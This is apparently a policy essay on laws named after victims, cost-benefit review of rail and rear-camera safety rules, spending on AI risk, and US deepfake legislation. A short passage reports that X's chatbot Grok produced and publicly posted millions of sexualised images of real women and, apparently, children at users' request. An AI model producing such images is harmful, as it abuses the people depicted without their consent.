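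Sheppard and colleagues cite interviews in which most participants in the federal legislative process thought a bill's title might affect whether it became law. In 2019 South Carolina's senators stopped naming their bills after people or animals, to keep emotion out of policymaking.

A law also passes more easily if the people it burdens are unpopular and its remedy looks cheap. Fourteen of the 47 laws changed criminal punishments, and all fourteen made them harsher. The federal Megan's Law left most of the work to the states. The Joshua Omvig Act ordered a programme to prevent suicide among veterans but authorised no money for it. By contrast, the James Zadroga Act, which set aside about $4.3 billion for people made ill by the September 11 attacks and their aftermath, took the longest to pass after its introduction, at 697 days. One law can't prove that cost causes delay, but a lack of sympathy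 for sick rescue workers is unlikely to explain this one.

### Did notification protect children?

Registration gives the police information about offenders, while notification gives it to the public. Megan's Law was about notification, so evidence that a police register works does not show that Megan's Law works.

The economists J. J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff (2011) used crime reports from 15 states to separate the effects of registration and notification. They estimated that a register of average size reduced reported sex offences by about 13%, mostly by protecting people who knew the offender. Notification seemed to deter people who had not yet offended, perhaps because they feared public exposure, but it appeared to increase reoffending among those already on the register. They suggested that people who have lost jobs, homes and friends through exposure have less to lose by committing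 another crime.

Amanda Agan (2011) was more sceptical of registers themselves, finding no fall in rape rates after states introduced them. Offenders released into states with registers were no less likely to reoffend. In Washington, D.C., knowing where registered offenders lived did little to help predict where sex crimes would happen.

In New Jersey, Kristen Zgoba and colleagues (2008) compared 550 sex offenders released before and after Megan's Law took effect. They found no reduction in sexual reoffending or in the number of victims, and no change in how soon offenders were rearrested. By 2007, the state's counties were spending about $3.9 million a year on the system. Zgoba and colleagues also examined the Adam Walsh Act, which ranks offenders by their crimes. Fanarraga reports that in 2016 they found that Florida offenders in the middle tier reoffended more often than those in the tier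 considered most dangerous.

The three evaluations differ on police registers, but none found that notification achieved its purpose of making known offenders less likely to reoffend. Small studies can miss modest benefits, and none of the three counts unreported crimes. Still, the combined evidence for notification is much weaker than a unanimous vote would suggest.

Data on who commits sex offences help to explain why. In 2000 a Bureau of Justice Statistics analysis of police records from 12 states found that relatives had committed 34% of sexual assaults on children, acquaintances 59% and strangers 7%. Notification can warn parents about an acquaintance with a record, such as a neighbour like Timmendequas, but it does little about a relative or family friend who has never been convicted. Jeffrey Sandler and colleagues (2008) found that people with no previous sexual conviction accounted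 for about 95% of sex-offence arrests in New York. Even if notification stopped every known offender from reoffending, such arrests would fall by only about 5% unless it also deterred first offences.

### The Laken Riley Act

On 22 February 2024, José Ibarra killed Laken Riley, a 22-year-old nursing student, while she was running on the University of Georgia campus. Ibarra, a Venezuelan, had entered the United States illegally in 2022, and the local police had cited him for shoplifting four months before the murder. Two weeks after Riley's death, the House passed a bill named after her by 251 votes to 170. The Senate, which Democrats controlled, did not take it up.

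Republicans won the Senate that November. In January 2025 the Senate passed an expanded version of the bill by 64 votes to 35, with the support of 12 Democrats, and the House approved it by 263 to 156. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 January as the first law of his second term. As with gun laws after mass shootings, the death put the issue on the agenda, but the bill passed only after control of the Senate changed. The votes against it also show that naming a bill after a victim does not end opposition when the parties already disagree.

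The Laken Riley Act requires immigration authorities to detain people who are in the country unlawfully and have been arrested for or charged with theft, shoplifting, assaulting an officer, or a crime that causes death or serious injury. It also lets states sue the federal government over some failures to enforce immigration law.

Supporters could point to an unusually direct link between the Laken Riley Act and the crime that prompted it. If the law had been in force, the authorities would have had to detain Ibarra after the shoplifting incident. Riley's mother backed the act and attended the signing, although Riley's father had complained in 2024 that politicians were using his daughter's death to win votes.

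Critics, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that an arrest is not a conviction, so the law could lock up someone the police had accused by mistake. They also argued that one murder gave a false picture of immigrants. Michael Light and colleagues (2020) found that police in Texas arrested undocumented immigrants for violent crimes at less than half the rate of people born in the United States. Supporters replied that Ibarra should not have been in the country at all, so his crime was preventable however law-abiding other immigrants are.

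The Texas figures are good evidence against the belief that undocumented immigrants are especially violent, but they don't settle whether the law is worthwhile. That depends on how many people arrested for offences such as shoplifting would go on to commit serious crimes, and on what it costs to detain them all. Immigration and Customs Enforcement estimated the cost at $26.9 billion in the first year. At $10 million per life saved, the top of the range that American regulators accepted in the 2000s, the act would have to prevent about 2,700 killings that year to justify that cost, or roughly one in six murders in the country. This calculation leaves out the lesser crimes that detention would prevent and the harm to people who would never have committed another offence.

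## Train control and rear-view cameras: cost-benefit review as a check

A *cost-benefit review* is an official comparison of a rule's expected costs and benefits, both usually stated in money. It may help correct laws made in alarm, because officials have to estimate how likely a harm is and how much of it the rule would prevent. In the United States, though, agencies usually conduct the review after Congress has passed the law.

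Two transport safety laws of 2008 illustrate the difficulty. Congress passed the train control law within five weeks of a train crash and the rear-view camera law more than five years after the death of a child. In both cases, the agency in charge calculated that the costs exceeded the benefits it could measure, but issued the rule anyway.

### Five weeks after Chatsworth

On 12 September 2008 a commuter train ran past a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. The NTSB, the federal transport safety board, found that the engineer had missed the signal because he was texting. It also cited the lack of *positive train control*, an automatic system that stops a train before it can pass a red signal, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone or run through a switch set the wrong way.

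The Rail Safety Improvement Act became law on 16 October, 34 days after the crash. It required train control by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous toxic chemicals. The NTSB (2015) had been calling for such a system for over 45 years. Kingdon's account of policy windows fits this case well.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) then had to write the detailed rules. It estimated that train control would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years, about 20 times the $674 million in accident losses it would prevent (FRA 2010). Both figures use a 3% annual discount rate, which counts later sums as worth less than the same sums today. Prevented deaths made up $269 million of the benefit. The FRA valued each life at $6 million, so this amounts to roughly three lives saved a year.

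Rare disasters could make such an estimate too low. Yet even if the system saved twice as many lives, its costs would be 14 times its measured benefits. Train control also does nothing to protect trespassers, as the Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) pointed out, and they make up a large share of the people American trains kill.

The better case for the system was commercial. The FRA thought more advanced versions could save fuel and help railroads run trains more punctually, and that these gains might close the gap within 18 to 24 years. Progressive Railroading's *Chlorine Institute to FRA* (2010) reports that a study for the chlorine industry, which ships its products by rail, concluded that the agency had understated the benefits by more than $12 billion. The railroads commissioned their own study, which concluded that there would be no substantial business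 benefits (Progressive Railroading, 2010). Both industries had money at stake, and the FRA said nobody had yet shown that the necessary improvements were feasible.

Congress could have known most of this before it voted. The Federal Railroad Administration had sent it a report on the costs and benefits in 2004, and had repeatedly cautioned against an immediate mandate while supporting the technology. By 2010 the agency had concluded that the act left it no room to act differently, though it admitted that the costs "would far exceed the benefits". It exempted some freight lines with little traffic, which saved about $142 million, or roughly 1% of the total. After the railroads sued, it also proposed dropping two tests that went beyond the act, which would spare about 10,000 miles of track, according to the Mercatus Center, a research group generally sceptical of regulation.

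Practical problems delayed the system far more than the cost-benefit review did. In 2012 the FRA warned that most railroads would miss the deadline, partly because they lacked radio spectrum and common technical standards (House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee, 2018). In 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with extensions to the end of 2020 for railroads that met certain conditions (Department of Transportation). Meanwhile, people died in accidents that train control would have prevented. Sumwalt (2018), testifying for the NTSB, listed derailments that killed four people in the Bronx in 2013 and eight in Philadelphia in May 2015. On 29 December 2020, 12 years after the act, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles.

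### What the White House office can do

Federal agencies send their most important draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. Since 1981 presidents have ordered agencies to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs and to choose the option with the largest net benefit. OIRA's staff check the agency's figures and circulate the draft to other departments. OIRA can ask for changes or send the rule back, and the agency normally can't publish it until the review is finished.

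This power comes from presidential orders, which can't repeal an act of Congress. According to Claims Journal's *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of Making Safer Cars* (2014), the benefits must justify the costs "unless Congress has required otherwise". If an act only permits an agency to regulate something, OIRA can in practice block the rule. If the act requires the agency to regulate, OIRA can still influence which technology the agency chooses, how strict the rule is and when it appears. But if the rule never appears, people harmed by the delay can ask a court to order the agency to issue it.

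### A camera in every car

In 2002 a father backing his SUV into the driveway killed his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen, whom he had not seen behind the car. The act named after Cameron became law in early 2008. It gave the Department of Transportation three years to expand drivers' view of the area behind them, but let the department choose among mirrors, sensors, cameras and other technology. The department could also set a new deadline if it explained why it could not meet the first.

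Sunstein (2019), in *Rear Visibility and Some Problems for Economic Analysis*, treats the act as evidence of the availability heuristic's power over Congress. Legislators had an estimate that the best equipment would cost about $350 a car, or more than $5 billion a year, but Sunstein found no sign that anyone had compared the costs with the benefits. When he later asked a senator who had been in office at the time what Congress had known, the senator had no idea what Sunstein was talking about. However, the five years of pressure suggest something slower than a panic, and they fit the pattern of persistent campaigning behind other laws named after victims.

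Sunstein ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012. In 2009, officials from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked for his view of three options. Mirrors would achieve almost nothing, and sensors not much more. Cameras would save the most lives and have the lowest cost per life saved, about $15 million.

Cameras were nevertheless the worst of the three options by the usual standard. OIRA instructs officials to subtract costs from benefits to find what society gains or loses. In the formal proposal of December 2010, cameras were projected to cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion a year and bring measured benefits of less than $1 billion. All three options had costs above their measured benefits, and the gap was largest for cameras because they cost the most. Sunstein encouraged NHTSA to consider them anyway, over the objections of some of his staff. He gave weight to the fact that only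 cameras would make a real difference, that very young children were at risk, and that some of the benefits were hard to measure. The review therefore depended on his judgment as well as on the cost and benefit estimates.

The proposal would have put cameras in all new cars by 2014. The department sent a draft of the final rule to the White House in November 2011, and it stayed there for more than a year and a half, according to Public Citizen, a campaign group. Automotive News (2014) counted four postponements and reported that the act's supporters in Congress blamed the White House. The Detroit News (2014) counted five and called the last a clear victory for carmakers who thought the rule too expensive. Officials also had good reasons to wait. The evidence came from tests under artificial conditions, and the department used the time to test another 143 drivers.

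In September 2013 campaign groups and two parents sued over the delay (Center for Effective Government, *White House Finalizes Long-Overdue Rule to Prevent Kids from Being Hurt*). NHTSA issued the rule the following spring, three years late, and it applied to all new cars from May 2018. The White House review had delayed the rule, but the act still required it.

### Comparing the two rules

By 2014 carmakers were fitting rear-view cameras voluntarily. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) projected that 73% of new vehicles would have them by 2018 without the rule, so the rule would affect only the other 27%. That reduced both its costs and its benefits. NHTSA expected cameras to save 58 to 69 lives a year once every vehicle had one, by about 2054, but the rule would account for only 13 to 15 of those lives.

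| | Train control | Rear-view cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Time from event to law | 34 days | More than 5 years |
| Annual cost | $870–880 million | $546–620 million |
| Measured annual benefit | $42–45 million | $265–396 million |
| Lives saved per year | About 3 | 13–15 |
| Net cost per life saved | $165–183 million | $15.9–26.3 million |
| Time from law to full compliance | 12 years | 10 years |

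The cost per life saved counts injuries as fractions of a life. For train control, both this cost and the number of lives saved are calculated from the FRA's totals. Train control cost about as much per life saved as Mueller and Stewart estimated for air marshals.

NHTSA argued that its figures left out important benefits. Many of the drivers in these accidents kill their own children, and the standard dollar value of a life does not include the parent's suffering. Cameras also make parking easier. The rule affected about 4.3 million new vehicles a year, and its estimated costs exceeded its estimated benefits by $161 million to $315 million. It would break even if the omitted benefits were worth $37 to $73 over each vehicle's lifetime.

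A survey suggests that drivers value cameras at more than that. In 2019 Sunstein found that about 56% of respondents would want a discount of at least $300 to buy a car without one. That figure is probably too high, because the choice was hypothetical and people tend to ask more for giving something up than they would pay to get it. But even $75 would cover the gap. Sunstein had helped to shape the rule he was defending, though these numbers make his defence fairly strong.

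No similar consideration justifies train control on safety grounds. If each life saved is valued at $6 million, train control would have to save about 140 more people every year for its benefits to equal its costs.

### Did the cameras work?

Rear-view cameras prevent some accidents, though probably fewer than drivers might expect. *Rearview cameras reduce police-reported backing crashes* (2016), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, compared cars with and without optional cameras and found 16% fewer backing crashes in cars that had them. Most of these crashes did not involve a pedestrian, so we can infer little from the figure about how well cameras protect children.

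The American Academy of Pediatrics (2025) announced that the number of children under five hurt by reversing vehicles at one trauma centre fell from 7.2 a year before the rule took full effect in 2018 to 2.7 a year afterwards. That drop of more than 60% is too large to credit to the rule, because NHTSA expected cameras to prevent at most about a third of these accidents, and many cars on the road after 2018 were older models without them. The study had only 71 patients and no comparison group.

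Deaths also fluctuate a great deal even with no rule in place. They fell from 274 in 2008 to 189 in 2011, years before NHTSA required cameras, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Backup cameras haven’t stopped drivers from backing into stuff* (2016).

### Proposals for a stronger check

A review after the vote comes too late to stop a bad law, so some scholars want expert advice to carry more weight earlier. In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, proposed a small group of experienced civil servants with the authority to compare risks across the whole government and move money from small risks to large ones.

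The case for such a group rests partly on a comparison the EPA made in the late 1980s. In *The Laws of Fear*, Sunstein (2001) reports that the public's five greatest worries about health included hazardous waste sites and radioactive waste. The agency's experts rated none of the five as a high risk, but they gave that rating to radon in houses, which the public put near the bottom. The agency concluded that its spending followed the public's list more than its experts'.

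Kuran and Sunstein supported a group like Breyer's and proposed several other reforms:

- a committee in Congress to rank risks, with authority over both laws and budgets
- outside scientists to check the evidence behind agencies' rules
- a stronger OIRA that would also press agencies to act on neglected dangers
- a public website giving the probability of each risk, with the evidence and the arguments on both sides

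Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein wanted to protect officials from sudden public demands long enough for someone to check the facts. They thought a risk committee might have limited the size of Superfund. In support, they cited an estimate that the government could save 60,000 more lives a year without spending more. Critics, including the law professor Lisa Heinzerling, later objected that the government had never adopted many of the wasteful measures behind that estimate.

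Train control is a hard test for these ideas. Congress already had the FRA's figures and ignored them, so a public website would probably have changed little. A committee able to hold up the bill might have done more, but its members would have faced the same pressure from voters as the rest of Congress in the weeks after the crash. Delay also does harm when the danger is real. According to Downs, public interest soon fades, and a bill postponed until the public is calm may never pass.

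Others think the existing check is too strong. Steinzor (2012) proposed that the president end White House review of individual rules, including OIRA's part in it. The long wait for the camera rule gives that view some support, though people would complain less if review delayed only bad rules. There is also a democratic objection to letting experts in any office overrule the public.

### The price of a life

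A cost-benefit review has to put a price on preventing a death. If 100,000 people would each pay $60 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $6 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life and estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs.

The economist Frank Ackerman and Heinzerling attacked this method in *Priceless* (2004). Workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are, or may have no safer job to go to. A worker who accepts a little more pay for a little more risk also hasn't named a price for their life. Ackerman and Heinzerling argued that benefits nobody can price tend to be left out of the calculation, and that discounting makes future deaths look trivial. At 7% a year, one of the two rates that American agencies used for both transport rules, a life saved in 40 years counts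 about a fifteenth as much as a life saved today.

They also argued, with Rachel Massey, that a cost-benefit test in the early 1970s would probably have rejected the first limits on lead in petrol, because scientists had not yet measured most of the harm. A decade later, with better data, analysts strongly supported removing lead. With a new technology, too, companies may be able to count the cost of regulation before anyone has measured the harm.

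Defenders of the method reply that every decision about safety implicitly puts a dollar value on a life, and that refusing to calculate it only hides the choice. The dispute matters more for the cameras than for train control. Valuing a life at two to three times NHTSA's figure of about $9 million would justify the cameras. The costs of train control would still be more than twice the benefits even if the value of lives and injuries were multiplied by ten.

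### When nobody knows the odds

Both agencies could draw on years of accident records, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Sunstein (2016) distinguishes risk, where people can put a probability on each outcome, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but not their probabilities. The break-even method that Mueller and Stewart applied to security spending can still help when the probabilities are unknown.

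Suppose that a rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. Their formula then gives the break-even chance per year:

$1 billion ÷ ($1 trillion × 0.5) = 0.2%

The rule pays for itself if the yearly chance of the catastrophe without it is above 0.2%. Suppose one expert puts that chance at 0.05% and another at 0.5%.

| Annual chance without the rule | Expected saving per year | Saving minus cost |
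|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $0.25 billion | −$0.75 billion |
| 0.2% | $1 billion | 0 |
| 0.5% | $2.5 billion | +$1.5 billion |

The rule is a waste of money if the first expert is right and a bargain if the second is. Averaging the two estimates does not settle the matter, because the answer depends on which average is used. The rule is worth its cost at the ordinary average, 0.275%, but not at the geometric mean, 0.16%, which lies halfway between the estimates in proportional terms.

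An official who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average. But the higher estimate supplies about 90% of that average, so the more alarmed expert largely determines the result. This gives anyone who wants a rule passed a reason to find an expert with a high estimate, and any company that opposes the rule a reason to discredit that expert.

Waiting for evidence does little to show which expert is right, because 20 years without a catastrophe is likely either way. The chance is 99% if the lower estimate is right and 90% if the higher one is.

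The share of the risk that the rule removes may be just as uncertain. If the rule removes 5% of the risk instead of half, the break-even chance rises to 2% a year, and its costs exceed its benefits on both experts' estimates. But the calculation may understate the rule's benefits, because it treats a $1 trillion loss as a thousand times as bad as a $1 billion one. Many people would pay extra to avoid a disaster from which a country might not recover.

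### Counting the costs of AI rules

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones started with a range of possible AI risks and asked how much it would be worth spending to reduce them. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. In most of the scenarios Jones considered, spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk was justified, even without counting future generations. Like the break-even example, the result depends on two unknowns, the chance of catastrophe and how much the spending would reduce it.

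Official estimates have dealt with more ordinary harms. In 2025 California's privacy agency narrowed its draft rules on automated decision tools, such as software that helps companies choose whom to hire. Its staff estimated that the changes cut the first-year cost to businesses from about $830 million to about $140 million, largely because far fewer companies would have to comply. That estimate was part of the argument before the rule was final, which the FRA's figures could not be for train control. But covering fewer companies may also reduce the rule's benefit.

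In January 2025, President Donald Trump told agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for every new one they proposed, and to keep the total cost of that year's new rules below zero after counting savings from repeals. In February he ordered independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to send their major rules to OIRA for review, which earlier presidents had largely not required.

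The February order extends cost-benefit review to agencies likely to handle AI. The January order limits only costs, so it treats a rule that prevents great harm the same as a useless rule that costs as much. Neither order lets OIRA cancel a duty that Congress has imposed, and neither applies to state legislatures, which have passed many of the country's AI laws. Congress receives estimates of what its bills would cost, as it did for rear-view cameras, but nobody has to tell it whether the benefits would be worth the money.

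## Deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

A *deepfake* is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen. Between October 2023 and January 2024, three sets of deepfakes alarmed Americans. Boys at two high schools made fake nude pictures of girls they knew, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X, and thousands of voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice. Officials responded to all three, but at very different speeds.

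### A day, a week and eight months

In early October 2023 a student at Aledo High School in Texas edited photographs of girls to make them look naked and shared the results. Elliston Berry, who was 14, was one of nine victims, according to Greeno (2025). Later that month girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey, including 14-year-old Francesca Mani, learned that boys there had done the same to them. The bill that became the TAKE IT DOWN Act was introduced on 18 June 2024, about eight and a half months after the Aledo images.

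Sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread widely on X from 24 January 2024. One post had about 47 million views before X suspended the account, and the company temporarily blocked searches for her name. On 30 January, senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of such deepfakes sue.

The calls in New Hampshire went out on 21 January, two days before the state's presidential primary, and urged Democrats to save their votes for November. The state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) announced that existing limits on automated calls applied to AI-generated voices.

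| Event | First official step | Time taken | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolgirls, October 2023 | TAKE IT DOWN Act introduced | About 8½ months | Law since May 2025 |
| Taylor Swift, January 2024 | DEFIANCE Act introduced | 6 days | Passed by the Senate twice, no vote in the House |
| Biden robocall, January 2024 | State investigation | 1 day | FCC ruling after 18 days |

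The FCC could act quickly because it was interpreting a 1991 law and had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls two months before the primary. Attorneys general from 26 states had urged it to adopt this interpretation only days before the calls. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said he had spent about $500 to alert people to the danger of AI. If that was his motive, he was an availability entrepreneur who created the event he wanted people to notice. The FCC fined him $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of all criminal charges in 2025.

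### How the school cases became a law

Berry's mother, Anna McAdams, spent months asking Snapchat to remove the pictures of her daughter. The company removed them only after Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, intervened. Cruz sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Berry and Mani testified at a Senate hearing in Dallas that June.

The Senate passed the bill in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended. The Senate passed it again, unanimously, on 13 February 2025, according to Daily Citizen, the news site of the Christian group Focus on the Family. Melania Trump took up the cause and invited Berry to the president's address to Congress in March. The House passed the bill on 28 April by 409 votes to 2, and President Donald Trump signed it on 19 May, about 19 months after the Aledo images.

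This resembles the slow family campaigns behind many laws named after victims more than it resembles a panic. Parts of the act were older than the school cases. Klobuchar had sponsored a federal ban on publishing intimate images without consent in early 2023. In 2022 Congress had given victims a right to sue over such images, and most states had made publishing them a crime. Berry's experience gave Congress a reason to add AI fakes and a deadline for removing them.

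### What the act requires

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. If the victim is under 18, they must prove an intent to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

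The second half of the act applies to websites and apps that mainly host what their users post. A victim can send a signed request that identifies the image and states in good faith that the victim did not consent to its publication. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a system for requests.

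*The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) identified two gaps in the law that a defendant might exploit. Congress did not define "publish", so a court might decide that sending an image to one person in a private message doesn't count as publishing. The criminal section names digital forgeries separately, while the removal section mentions only "intimate visual depictions", so a platform could argue that it need not remove deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service also set out the opposite reading, which seems stronger, because the act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

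### Will platforms remove too much?

Most critics accept the criminal ban and object to the removal duty. Law professors Jess Miers and Eric Goldman warn in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Goldman's blog, that this duty endangers any service that hosts other people's content. A person who wants an embarrassing but lawful picture removed can falsely call it intimate. The act sets no specific penalty for false requests, gives the person who posted the picture no right of appeal, and protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

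The penalty for leaving a picture up can give platforms a reason to remove pictures that the Act probably doesn't cover. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), a guide from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty. Suppose that keeping a picture online is worth $1 to a platform, and that one in every 1,000 failures to remove an image after a valid request results in the maximum penalty. The platform is then better off removing any reported picture with more than about a 2% chance of being covered by the Act, unless it can check the request cheaply.

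Experience with copyright partly supports the worry. Jennifer Urban and colleagues (2016) studied a sample of requests to remove allegedly infringing material, most of them sent to Google by automated systems. About 4% named the wrong work, and nearly 30% were questionable in some way. Copyright law at least lets people contest a removal and sue over deliberate misrepresentation.

Politicians could also abuse the removal duty. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the bill himself, saying nobody was treated worse online than he was. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group that had campaigned for a federal criminal ban, welcomed the ban but thought the removal provision was open to misuse and might not help victims.

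Supporters reply that victims can't wait for a court. *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Becomes Law*, by NNEDV, a network of groups against domestic violence, describes victims asking one platform after another to remove the same images, while the delay threatens their jobs, homes and safety. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, argued that the act resembles restrictions on speech that the Supreme Court already allows, such as those on obscenity.

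An experiment on X supports their case for a legal duty. In 2024, researchers led by Li Qiwei at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented people. They reported 25 as copyright violations, which X had a legal reason to act on, and X removed all of them within about a day. They reported the other 25 under X's own policy against nudity without consent, and X removed none in three weeks.

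The case for a deadline is therefore good, but it is not a reason to leave out safeguards against false requests. Congress could let users appeal after a removal without slowing the removal. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws similar to the act's criminal provisions, but those rulings did not concern a duty to remove content. Figures on wrongful removals would help settle the dispute, but the act doesn't require platforms to publish any.

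### Enforcement so far

In April 2026, nearly 11 months after the criminal ban took effect, James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under it. He had used more than 100 AI models to create over 700 illicit images, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026). He also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported that a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison in September. The new offence carries at most three years, so the other crimes probably account for most of the sentence.

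Federal agents arrested two more men in May for publishing thousands of deepfakes, according to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026). In June the Justice Department seized websites that published fake nudes of famous women. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) cites the legal news site Court Watch, which counted three successful prosecutions by July, all against people who had targeted several women. Court Watch's reporters doubted that the act would reach a former boyfriend or classmate who targets one person. The school cases that inspired the act were much closer to that kind of abuse.

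The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May, after writing to 15 large companies to remind them of the deadline. It then sent warning letters to a dozen websites, and in September it was still encouraging victims to report platforms that ignored their requests. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have sued any platform.

### Grok and the DEFIANCE Act

Around the end of 2025, users of X began asking its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress women and girls in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Grok's developer, xAI, limited the feature in mid-January 2026.

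The TAKE IT DOWN Act was already law but was of limited use because platforms did not have to honour removal requests for another four months. The act also covers only nudity and sexually explicit conduct, and many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear.

On 13 January, during the scandal, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, as it had in July 2024. The bill would fill a gap in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which gives victims no right to sue. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a page that tracks the bill, victims could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of them without consent, or who asked for one and received it. They could claim $150,000 in damages, or $250,000 if the image was connected with stalking, harassment or sexual assault. Labelling the image as fake would not be a defence.

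The House had not voted on the bill by 2 December 2026, although it had nearly 60 sponsors from both parties. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) cites a Politico report in which four people working on the bill said Republican leaders were blocking it to avoid giving a victory to its main Democratic sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who might run for president in 2028. These sources were anonymous, and the Republican committee chairman, Jim Jordan, called the bill very important. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected to the bill itself in 2024, arguing that it could expose platforms to a flood of lawsuits even if they tried to remove deepfakes.

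The television personality Paris Hilton went to the Capitol on 17 November to ask the House to vote on the bill. She said there were more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). The bill will lapse if the House does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. Two famous victims and a worldwide scandal have kept the issue on the agenda for almost three years, but House leaders decide whether to schedule a vote.

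### How common are sexual deepfakes?

The school deepfakes seem to be typical of a common harm, unlike mass shootings, which account for very few gun deaths. Thorn, a child-safety charity, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and one in eight knew a victim of sexual deepfakes, Daily Citizen reported. About one in 17 said they had been victims themselves. In a Center for Democracy & Technology survey, 15% of high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school during the 2023–24 school year.

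Asking people whether they have been victims themselves gives the best estimate of how common victims are, because many people can know the same victim. If all 1,000 students at a school knew one of the nine girls in a case like Aledo's, every student would report knowing a victim, though fewer than 1% were victims.

Thorn's figure of one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 20 would be about two million people. Sampling error could move that figure by more than a percentage point either way. Some respondents may have counted pictures made without AI, and others may not know that a deepfake of them exists. Even if the true figure were a tenth as large, there would be about 200,000 victims.

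International data also suggest that the harm is common. UNICEF reported in 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Counts of reported incidents are less useful. Malwarebytes cites a 257% rise in deepfake incidents in 2024, but reports can increase because more people know what a deepfake is.

Widely reported deepfake cases drew legislators' attention to a real and frequent harm that had existed before those cases. In 2019, the company Deeptrace searched the internet and found 14,678 deepfake videos, 96% of them pornographic. Congress could have acted years earlier, though the tools were harder for schoolboys to use then.

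### The election that deepfakes did not decide

Before 2024, many people feared that deepfakes would mislead enough voters to change election results. The New Hampshire robocall seemed to confirm the danger. The state estimated that it reached between 5,000 and 25,000 people, but Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate.

Researchers found few signs of the feared effect that year. Sam Stockwell and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute in London identified 16 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes during Britain's general election, and 11 across the European and French elections. They found no evidence that these changed any result. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 political deepfakes from elections around the world. They found that half were not meant to deceive, and argued that someone could have made content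 similar to the rest cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related misinformation its fact-checkers rated in several major countries.

An earlier experiment suggests why the effect was small. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed some of their 5,750 American participants a deepfake of a politician in an invented scandal. Nearly half believed it, but participants who read or heard the same false story were about as likely to.

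These studies count fakes that became public, so they could miss ones that spread in private messages. They also can't rule out an effect in a very close race. In Slovakia in 2023, a fake recording of a party leader circulated two days before an election his party lost, and nobody can tell whether it affected the result. The evidence shows that the fear was exaggerated for the 2024 elections, but it is a weaker guide to later ones because AI tools have improved a great deal since then.

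States legislated against both kinds of deepfake anyway. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that by March 2026 nearly all states had laws against intimate deepfakes, and more than half had laws on deceptive AI content in election campaigns. It adds that the belief that fakes are everywhere is also harmful, because it makes genuine recordings easier to dismiss.

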